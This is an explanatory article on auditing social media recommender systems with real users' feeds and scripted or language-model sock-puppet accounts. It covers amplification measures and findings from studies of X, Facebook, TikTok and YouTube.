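# Using AI Agents to Audit Recommender Systems

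## What recommender systems do and what an outside audit measures

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. It fills the main feed on Facebook, TikTok and X, picks the next video on YouTube, and suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Since every user gets a different feed, an outsider cannot learn what a platform promotes just by opening the app. Researchers have therefore adapted a method from studies of racial discrimination in housing, which sent out testers and compared how landlords treated them. On a platform, the tester is often a sock-puppet account, which an auditor creates and controls to record what the platform shows it. Scripts have usually determined what these accounts click on, but since 2024 some accounts have used language models instead.

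### From a user's history to a feed

Platforms hold far too many items to score every one for every user, so recommender systems select items in stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced these stages through the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in 15 different ways, such as liking or replying, and a weighted sum of those probabilities becomes the post's score. Further rules adjust the score, such as one that, with the default settings in the code, multiplies it by 0.5625 for replies from accounts the user does not follow. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last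 stage adds advertisements.

Other platforms predict different things, such as how long a user will watch on YouTube, but the logic is much the same. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), most large systems estimate how similar users reacted to similar posts. They judge similarity between users by whom they follow, their demographics and their past behaviour. Behaviour counts most because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos. Age, gender and location help mainly when a user has just joined, and their importance fades quickly as the record grows. This matters for audits because test accounts are usually new.

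X has since moved further in this direction. X (2026) says in the notes to its May 2026 code release that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, ranks the feed using the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The company says it has removed every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules.

### The recommendation loop

What a user does today shapes what the platform shows tomorrow, which in turn shapes what the user can do next. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put this loop into symbols. An account has attributes S that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age or a location guessed from the internet address. It also has a history H of everything it has seen and done. At each step t:

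- Zₜ ~ A(S, Hₜ₋₁): the platform's algorithm A draws an item Z, with odds that depend on the attributes and the history so far.
- Bₜ ~ π(Zₜ): the user responds with an action B, following a behaviour policy π, which is whatever rule or habit turns items into actions.
- Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (Zₜ, Bₜ): the item and the action join the history, and the next step begins.

An auditor who runs the account knows S, H and π, so only A is unknown, but the loop makes A hard to determine. A tester can probe an ordinary classifier, such as one that sorts photographs, with a fixed set of inputs. The input to a recommender is a whole trajectory, and there are too many trajectories to try them all. Two accounts that differ by a single early like may see quite different feeds a week later.

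The loop also includes parts of the platform that people do not normally call "the algorithm". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* lists search, content moderation and the feature that suggests accounts to follow. Users can follow the suggested accounts, and the ranking model uses their follow lists, so a bias in the suggestions will show up later in the feed.

### Why outsiders work with a black box

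Independent auditors nearly always have black-box access, which means they can see what a system returns for given inputs, but not its code, model or data. Companies treat these internals as trade secrets. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Auditing Algorithms* that disclosing them would also help spammers, who would read the code too. Reddit published most of its code at the time but withheld the part that protected its voting system from manipulation.

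Sandvig and colleagues doubted that an auditor could learn much from the code alone. No line of it will explicitly tell the system to discriminate. The system's behaviour depends on both the code and the data it runs on, so an auditor has to feed in data and examine the results.

X's releases support this. The 2025 version has roughly 615,000 lines, and Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish. The missing pieces include the ranking model and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which the public code sets to zero. A reader can therefore learn that X predicts replies and likes, but not which of them it rewards more. X published a newer system on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported, and in May added a trained two-layer "mini" model that outsiders can run.

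The secrecy may matter less than it seems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms argues that the big platforms' systems are alike and that their engineers discuss them openly at conferences. But the companies rarely publish how those systems affect what people see. If so, auditors are at least right to measure outputs.

### From housing testers to sock puppets

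An audit means querying an algorithm repeatedly and systematically, observing the outputs, and drawing inferences about how it works. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) quotes this definition from Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021). In the strongest designs, the auditor varies one input, holds the rest fixed, and compares the outputs.

Sandvig and colleagues trace algorithm audits to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the in-person version, matched testers apply for the same flat, job or loan. Because two people always differ in more than race, other researchers instead sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. A sock-puppet account is more like a résumé than a tester, because an auditor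 can make two accounts identical except for one attribute. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit usually investigates one company, which may well oppose it.

Sandvig and colleagues sorted the possible designs into five.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code | Code without its data reveals little about behaviour |
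| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users, or collects what they saw with their consent | No random assignment, so causes stay unclear; a varied sample is expensive |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated requests without posing as a user | No random assignment; likely breach of the platform's terms |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs software that poses as users | Deception, false data and legal risk |
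| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Cost |

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising and expected legal problems to rule out sock puppets in many important cases, but researchers used sock puppets anyway.

To test whether X treats older users differently, an auditor can give two accounts the same behaviour policy and change only the birth date. Their histories may still diverge, but any systematic divergence then begins with the platform's response to the date. Comparing the feeds of real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds does not isolate that response, because the two groups also like and follow different things. Morosini and colleagues observe that comparisons of scripted accounts often have the same flaw, when the script for an "older user" changes the behaviour along with the birth date.

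A language-model agent, or audit agent, is a sock-puppet account that uses a language model to choose its actions. The model reads each item together with a persona, a written description of the user it should act as, and picks a response, such as liking or ignoring the item.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Many audits report that a platform "amplifies" some kind of content, but the word has no settled meaning. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) found it poorly defined across academia, civil society and industry. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) found people using it in three senses: that content spread further than it would have under a different design, that the platform simply showed it, or that users saw it without asking. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) proposed a narrower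 term, "relative algorithmic amplification", for the change in how widely content is shown when one algorithm replaces another and user behaviour stays the same.

On X the usual comparison is between the algorithmic feed, which orders posts by predicted interest, and the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first. Morosini and colleagues calculate what share of the posts in each feed has some property, such as being toxic, for each account on each day. They then use two measures:

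**Amplification ratio** = (average share in the algorithmic feed ÷ average share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

**Algorithmic lift** = share in the algorithmic feed − share in the chronological feed, in percentage points

The amplification ratio can look large even when the lift is small. Suppose an account's algorithmic feed is 0.6% toxic and its chronological feed is 0.2% toxic. The amplification ratio is 200%, but the lift is only 0.4 percentage points, or two extra toxic posts in every 500. Morosini and colleagues use the ratio to describe the platform as a whole and the lift to compare individual accounts from day to day, partly because on many days an account's chronological feed contains no toxic posts, which leaves the ratio undefined. Neither measure isolates the effect of ranking, because X's algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

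The same feed can give a different result when measured against a different baseline. If 1% of all posts on the platform are toxic, a random feed would also be 1% toxic, and the same account's algorithmic feed, at 0.6%, reduces toxic content by 40%. If the user would have chosen posts of which 0.6% were toxic without the algorithm, there is no amplification.

None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and does not filter spam, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new upload would be useless. A chronological baseline also hides past favouritism. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, 100 accounts had interests drawn from the same distribution, but the ranking gave a few of them an unearned boost for 50 rounds, and users followed some of the accounts they saw. The favoured accounts gained followers,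 which made them common in the chronological feed. Measured against that feed, a small continuing boost then appeared as suppression.

A recommender that picks at random can score badly or well depending on the measure. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares recommendations with each user's own history, and by that measure a random recommender amplified content with warnings the most on one of its datasets.

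What users would have chosen for themselves is perhaps the most appealing baseline and the hardest to observe. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the share of a topic a user would consume by choosing from the whole catalogue, with each item's odds proportional to its value to that user. Researchers can set those values in a simulation, but on a real platform they have to ask users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users which tweets they wanted to see and built an alternative feed from the answers. However, this feed could only reorder tweets the study had already collected.

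### What accounts see, what people see and what it does to them

Audits often run together three questions that need different evidence.

*What does the platform show a given account?* A sock-puppet audit answers this directly, because the auditor sets the account's attributes and its behaviour.

What a platform shows real people depends on how they behave, and a test account may not behave like any of them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. When users who started with one far-right item clicked on recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead chose according to their preferences, they consumed extreme topics less than they would have with no recommender. The extreme topics were niche, and most users passed them over. The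 model is very simple and the researchers ran it with one set of parameters, so it cannot establish what happens on YouTube, but it does show that a single recommender can push random clickers towards extreme content while steering users who follow their preferences away from it. To generalize from test accounts to the public, an auditor needs accounts that behave realistically and an estimate of how many people resemble each one.

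Evidence of how the exposure affects people has to come from people, because a sock puppet can record every post in a feed for months but has no opinions for the feed to change. Milli and colleagues asked participants how each tweet made them feel, and found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected left readers feeling worse about their political opponents than the chronological ones did. Those were immediate reactions, and lasting effects take longer to measure. According to Stray and colleagues, users in some experiments have needed three to six months to adapt to a changed algorithm.

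## Audits that use real people's feeds

Platforms run some experiments on their own users, alone or with academics. In other experiments, researchers pay volunteers to change a setting or install a browser extension, without asking the platform. Both kinds can identify causes because the researchers assign feeds at random. Researchers can also ask users for a copy of what they saw. These donated feeds show what the platform delivered to those users, but not how it affected them.

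### Experiments run by or with the platform

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which still had nearly two million daily active accounts, to see whose posts the ranking favoured. The team, which included Twitter employees, compared the group with a 4% sample of everyone else. For several months in 2020, they counted how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. Their amplification ratio is based on the number of people reached, whereas Morosini and colleagues base theirs on the number of posts in a feed.

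In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany there was no significant difference. But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party.

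Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, and ranking doubles each one's reach to 200. If they still reach the same people, the party's amplification is 100%. If their audiences no longer overlap, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%, although each politician's amplification is still 100%. So the study shows that ranking brought right-wing parties to more people, which is a weaker claim than saying Twitter boosted the typical right-wing politician. It also found that far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

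The results for news outlets depended on which company's ratings were used to classify them. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets on the left and right gained more than centrist ones. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, partisan outlets on the left gained unusually little.

Even an experiment of this size did not fully isolate the effect of the ranking. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, which would mean their figures understate the true effect. Twitter had also used the same comparison to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing.

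Meta let outside academics take part in a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, political attitudes and affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party) did not measurably change.

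In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) instead pushed down posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a user's politics, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded sources fell to 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of the eight attitude measures changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also had data on every active adult user in the United States, which no outside audit could have collected. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones, and political posts made up only 6.9% of the feed.

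*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes research partnerships with platforms as rare, ad hoc and highly selective. In the Meta project, the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the company was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods.

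The project also had a problem with its baseline. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm after the election to slow the spread of voter-fraud claims, and that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the changes reduced misinformation in the feed, so for part of the study the chronological feed was compared with an algorithmic feed that had less misinformation than usual. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

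Ranking also affects what people post, and no experiment on viewers can detect this effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the posts available for anyone to see. If Meta gives a few thousand users a different feed, the people who write the posts have no reason to change what they write.

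### Experiments without the platform's help

X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so outsiders can compare the two without the company's permission. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown their participants, then asked the participants about every tweet in random order. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall than the chronological feed's, but liked its political tweets less. Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of the algorithm's political tweets and 11% of the chronological feed's, so the algorithm did not shut out opposing views.

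Each participant rated both feeds, so differences between people cannot explain these gaps. However, the design captures only the top of the feed and participants' immediate reactions.

In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on it, and measured their attitudes after about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The study was completed by 4,965 people. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

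Switching participants from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

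Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Users who were given the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Those who left it for the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts. This could also be why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes among Meta's users, since they only switched the algorithm off.

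I would not treat that as settled, because the platforms and years differ too.

The result for switching the algorithm on also comes from about 1,200 people who had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure. Neither study found an effect on affective polarization.

To test a ranking that X does not offer, researchers can use a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears on screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one. The extension intercepts the posts as the page loads and sends them to a server, where a language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Posts that express at least four of them move down or up the feed, depending on the participant's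 group. The first load takes about three seconds longer than usual.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the first three days were a baseline. Afterwards, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American public opinion. The confidence intervals are wide, and the lower bound for the warming effect is only 0.15 degrees.

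The effect on engagement is less clear. The preprint reported no significant change in time spent or likes. The paper later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants whose feeds had less partisan animosity spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

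In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Most of the ten main outcomes, including well-being and news knowledge, did not change.

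These experiments show how a different ranking would affect people, but not how much hostile content X's own algorithm adds. Piccardi and colleagues think the algorithm probably amplifies hostile content, because political posts get more engagement than other posts. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the inference.

### Feeds that users hand over

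A donated feed can fill that gap if it includes a baseline. Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra money to save the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds with a browser extension and upload the file. Compared with the other feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts (by 2.9 percentage points), liberal posts (by 1.0 point), and posts from political activists (by 5.9 points). The share of posts from news organizations was 15.5 points lower, a fall of more than half.

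*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X shows people what they care about, using feeds donated by 715 active American users. The researchers recruited them in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and tradition, and a browser extension collected both of their feeds. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values.

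The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The team's own account, Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, makes a narrower claim. People engaged with plenty of posts that matched their values, mostly by liking them, but often replied to posts that did not. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to influence the feed more than likes did. X's published code had not shown which of the two had more influence.

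The mismatch was more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans. The team's evidence suggests that Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. But the study is observational, and Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. He said X changed the reply predictor in July 2026 to favour friends' posts, and "ragebait" fell by an order of magnitude. If so, X had already replaced the system in the study before the paper came out.

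### Who takes part, and what it costs

Real users have to be found, paid and kept. The longest of these studies lost most of its participants before the last survey.

| Study | Length | Completed first survey | Completed last survey | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | 1,662 | 1,256 | 76% |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 6,043 | 4,965 | 82% |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | 16,823 | 3,739 | 22% |

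Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between participants who dropped out and those who stayed, so dropout may not have biased their comparison, but it still makes small effects harder to detect. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test reliably whether the algorithm affects different kinds of users differently.

Volunteers also differ from users in general. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 78% leaned Democratic, compared with 60% of Twitter users in a 2018 Pew survey. In Stray and colleagues' sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. X's user base moved from leaning Democratic to leaning Republican between 2020 and 2024, according to *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025), which draws on nationally representative surveys. Quotas like those of Epstein and colleagues can correct the party balance, but not differences that nobody measured,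 such as willingness to let a stranger record your feed. Browser extensions work on desktop computers, so they miss what people see in mobile apps.

Many people seem unwilling to share their feeds. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' first survey, 784 (13%) ran the extension. Some of the others may not have had Chrome on a desktop computer, but some may have declined because a feed can reveal their politics and contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers need consent, secure storage and a way for participants to withdraw. Platforms have also threatened some donation projects with legal action.

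Researchers can build their own feeds on open platforms such as Bluesky without special permission, which removes part of the problem. Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend these platforms for experiments, but such experiments cannot show what X or TikTok recommends.

### Groups that the feed has already shaped

Classifying users by whom they follow is risky in an audit of whether X treats conservatives differently, because X's algorithm can influence whom they follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led some people to follow conservative activists, which would affect who the audit counted as conservative. Any difference between the groups would then reflect both how the platform responds to conservatives and how it had influenced who was in each group.

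The same problem affects Nyhan and colleagues' measure of like-minded content. They rated each Facebook Page by the predicted politics of the people who followed it or shared its posts. Facebook's recommendations influence who follows a Page, so they could also influence whether it counts as like-minded. Epstein and colleagues asked people for their party, which avoids classifying them by their behaviour on the platform but does not undo the effect of earlier feeds on what they now reply to.

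The algorithm also changes the chronological baseline, as in the Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for participants who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not, which implies shares of about 24% and 15%. If conservative accounts made up 30% of the algorithmic feed in both cases, the algorithmic feed's lift over the chronological feed would be 15 points for someone new to the algorithm but only 6 points for someone it had already influenced.

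### What an audit agent could replace

An audit agent starts with an empty history, so its first feed does not reflect years of earlier recommendations. The auditor can also change one attribute and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with volunteers. Agents do not drop out of a six-month study, and they can represent groups that rarely answer surveys. Using agents also means that participants do not have to hand over their own feeds, although the agents still record other people's posts.

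But an agent has no opinions to change, so it cannot replace most of these experiments. It also lacks the friends and the long record of behaviour that shape a real user's feed.

Small errors in an agent's behaviour could matter a great deal. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm's influence lasted because people chose to follow new accounts, so an agent that follows too few or too many would get a different feed. Replies are even harder to imitate because people write them rarely and often in anger. An agent that replied only to posts its persona agreed with would miss the process that Epstein and colleagues think drives the mismatch on X.

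## Audits with test accounts run by hand or by script

In the simplest audits, someone opens a test account, uses it for a few hours and notes what appears. For larger audits, auditors write a script that browses by fixed rules, so they can run hundreds of accounts and compare them.

### A single account run by hand

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a watchdog group, published a report on how Instagram's algorithm promotes antisemitic posts. Meta, which owns Instagram, said the report contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how a reporter at the news site Futurism checked the report's claims by opening a new account and searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The results mixed celebrations of Jewish culture with hateful memes.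 Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When the reporter repeated the searches, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial.

According to the article's title, Instagram was responding to the searches, but the reporter also tapped on some of the antisemitic posts and scrolled through a handful of accounts that shared them, without liking or following anything. Instagram may have been responding to the taps.

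Meta replied that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case", but did not dispute what Instagram had shown. A single account is enough to prove that a new user can go from searching for "rabbi" to a feed full of Nazi propaganda in an hour. Meta's objection is fair about how typical the test was, since one account cannot show how many people get such a feed.

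Finding the cause would have taken at least two more accounts. One would have run the same searches and tapped on nothing. The other would have searched for "church" and "priest" and tapped on hostile posts in the same way. The reporter would also have needed to repeat each run, in case the first result was a fluke, and to use a clean phone, in case Instagram recognized the old one.

### How a scripted audit works

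With a script, extra accounts and repeated runs become affordable. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used them to test whether TikTok treated Democrats and Republicans alike. Their audit went through six steps:

1. Create the accounts. Each week for 27 weeks, the team opened 21 new TikTok accounts with common American names and ages between 22 and 24. Each account had its own phone. Faked GPS coordinates and private servers made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia.
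2. Train them. Democratic accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, for one minute each, and Republican accounts did the same with Republican channels. The team had paired the channels by followers and likes. Neutral accounts, which ran only in Georgia, skipped this step.
3. Let them browse by a rule. After a day's rest, every account opened TikTok's For You feed once an hour and watched ten videos, for up to ten seconds each. This went on for six days.
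4. Record what the platform recommends. The script saved the web address of every video, 284,093 in all.
5. Label the videos. Two language models, with a third as tiebreaker, read each transcript and decided whether the video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only 23% of the distinct videos had a transcript.
6. Compare the groups. The team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and counted the same number of videos for both.

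Many runs fail. Ibrahim and colleagues started 567, of which 323 met their standard of at least 150 videos, lowered from the 500 they had registered in advance. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots. The team's *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the Texas phones lost their internet connection in late July, when nobody was there to fix it.

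Auditors adapt these steps to the platform and the question. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used computers in the country instead of faking their location. It separately recorded the homepage, the search results, the video that plays next and the sidebar suggestions. It used each test account only once so that nothing carried over between runs. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reused accounts but cleared their history after each run. Its accounts first watched videos on one topic until that topic filled their recommendations, then tried different ways of getting rid of it.

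A script can also control exactly what a test account has watched before the audit begins. For *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026) gave YouTube sock puppets watch histories in which 0%, 25% or 50% of the videos were harmful. They ran 1,000 puppets in each of 18 conditions. Each puppet went through 30 rounds of receiving recommendations and choosing one.

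### Two audits of the 2024 US election

On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content that favoured the other side. Most of this opposing content attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those Republican accounts saw. Ibrahim and colleagues report the 11.5 and 7.5 gaps as percentages, but they are evidently percentage points, since Democratic accounts saw about twice as much hostile material.

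The team built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed only public measures of popularity, such as likes and follower counts. None produced a skew as large as the one the team observed. TikTok also uses measures that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch, so popularity could still be part of the explanation.

The training videos may matter more, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones belonged mostly to independent creators. If TikTok treats people who watch politicians differently from people who watch independent creators, some of the gap would come from that difference and not from party. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to know the cause.

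The accounts' browsing rule also affected the results. They watched every recommended video for the same short time, whereas a real partisan would have lingered on some and skipped others. After training, the accounts therefore gave TikTok no further sign of what they liked. The share of political videos jumped after training, then declined through the week but stayed above the level in the neutral accounts.

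*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) studied X's For You feed using 120 accounts that never liked, clicked or replied. Thirty followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, 30 followed right-leaning media and Republican politicians, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. For six weeks around the election, a script saved each account's feed four times a day, collecting 9.79 million posts in total.

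Ye and colleagues wanted to study only posts from accounts that the test accounts did not follow. A chronological feed contains no such posts, so they used the balanced accounts as the baseline. For each person posting on X, they calculated an exposure E: how often that person's posts appeared per 1,000 posts in a feed, with more weight for posts near the top. They then calculated the following for left-leaning accounts, and the equivalent for right-leaning ones:

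**Amplification** = ((E in left-leaning feeds + 1) ÷ (E in balanced feeds + 1) − 1) × 100%

Adding 1 keeps the ratio defined for people who never appear in the balanced feeds, but it also shrinks the result for people who rarely appear. Someone with an exposure of 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds has an amplification of 50% instead of 100%.

X showed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more from people on their own side. The people it amplified gained an average of 37% in visibility in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones. Elon Musk, X's owner, was among those who lost the most visibility in left-leaning feeds.

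The feeds of the accounts that followed nobody leaned right. Among the 20 people X showed these accounts most, right-leaning ones accounted for 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones for 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues' volunteers donated, the algorithmic ones also had more conservative posts than the chronological ones. But Ye and colleagues had no measure of what people were posting at the time or how popular it was, so they could not tell whether X favoured conservatives or whether conservative posts were simply more common or more popular.

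### Rabbit holes

Scripted audits are probably best known for the claim that platforms lead users down "rabbit holes", feeds that narrow to a single subject. Much of that claim's fame comes from a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok, described in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022). One of the Journal's accounts, presented as a 24-year-old from Kentucky, watched videos twice if they had tags such as #depression or #sad, and once otherwise. After 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the account were about depression.

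Aarne tried to reproduce the Journal's result in Finland and found little or no personalization, whatever interest the accounts had. Aarne thinks the most likely explanation is a change TikTok had announced in December 2021, when it said it would diversify its recommendations and test ways to avoid showing series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness. It is hard to be sure, because Aarne used a different script in a different country and the Journal never published its methods in detail.

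Other studies have found substantial personalization on TikTok. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. Boeker and Urman (2022) reported that language, location, likes and follows all affected the feed, and Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that TikTok amplified content matching an account's interests within about 200 videos. Either TikTok's changes did not last or they never applied to most subjects.

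Haroon and colleagues make the largest claims about YouTube. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an early version of their study, describes accounts that each watched videos of one political ideology. A script then recorded the homepage and followed a trail of "up next" videos. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of the final version (2023), the accounts represented five positions from left to right, and YouTube consistently recommended videos that matched the partisan accounts' positions.

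Srba and colleagues' *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2023) tested whether an account can get out of a misinformation filter bubble. Their test accounts watched videos that promoted misinformation and then videos that debunked it. Misinformation did not take over the recommendations for every topic, but where it did, watching the debunking videos reduced it.

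Rabbit-hole effects can also be very small. Li and colleagues mainly tested tools that hide harmful videos, but they also ran puppets without one. In the example they give, the harmful share of those puppets' recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points over 30 rounds. An account that watches only depressing videos is an extreme case of how people use TikTok.

### Accounts that act like minors

Researchers can't reasonably ask children to scroll through harmful videos, so they use test accounts to check how platforms treat children. In *#BigTech @Minors*, Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when children lie about their age to open an account. The researchers ran accounts on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok that behaved like users of different ages. After one session, accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds were getting almost seven times as much child-directed content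 as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. Accounts that behaved like struggling teenagers received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than those that behaved like other teenagers.

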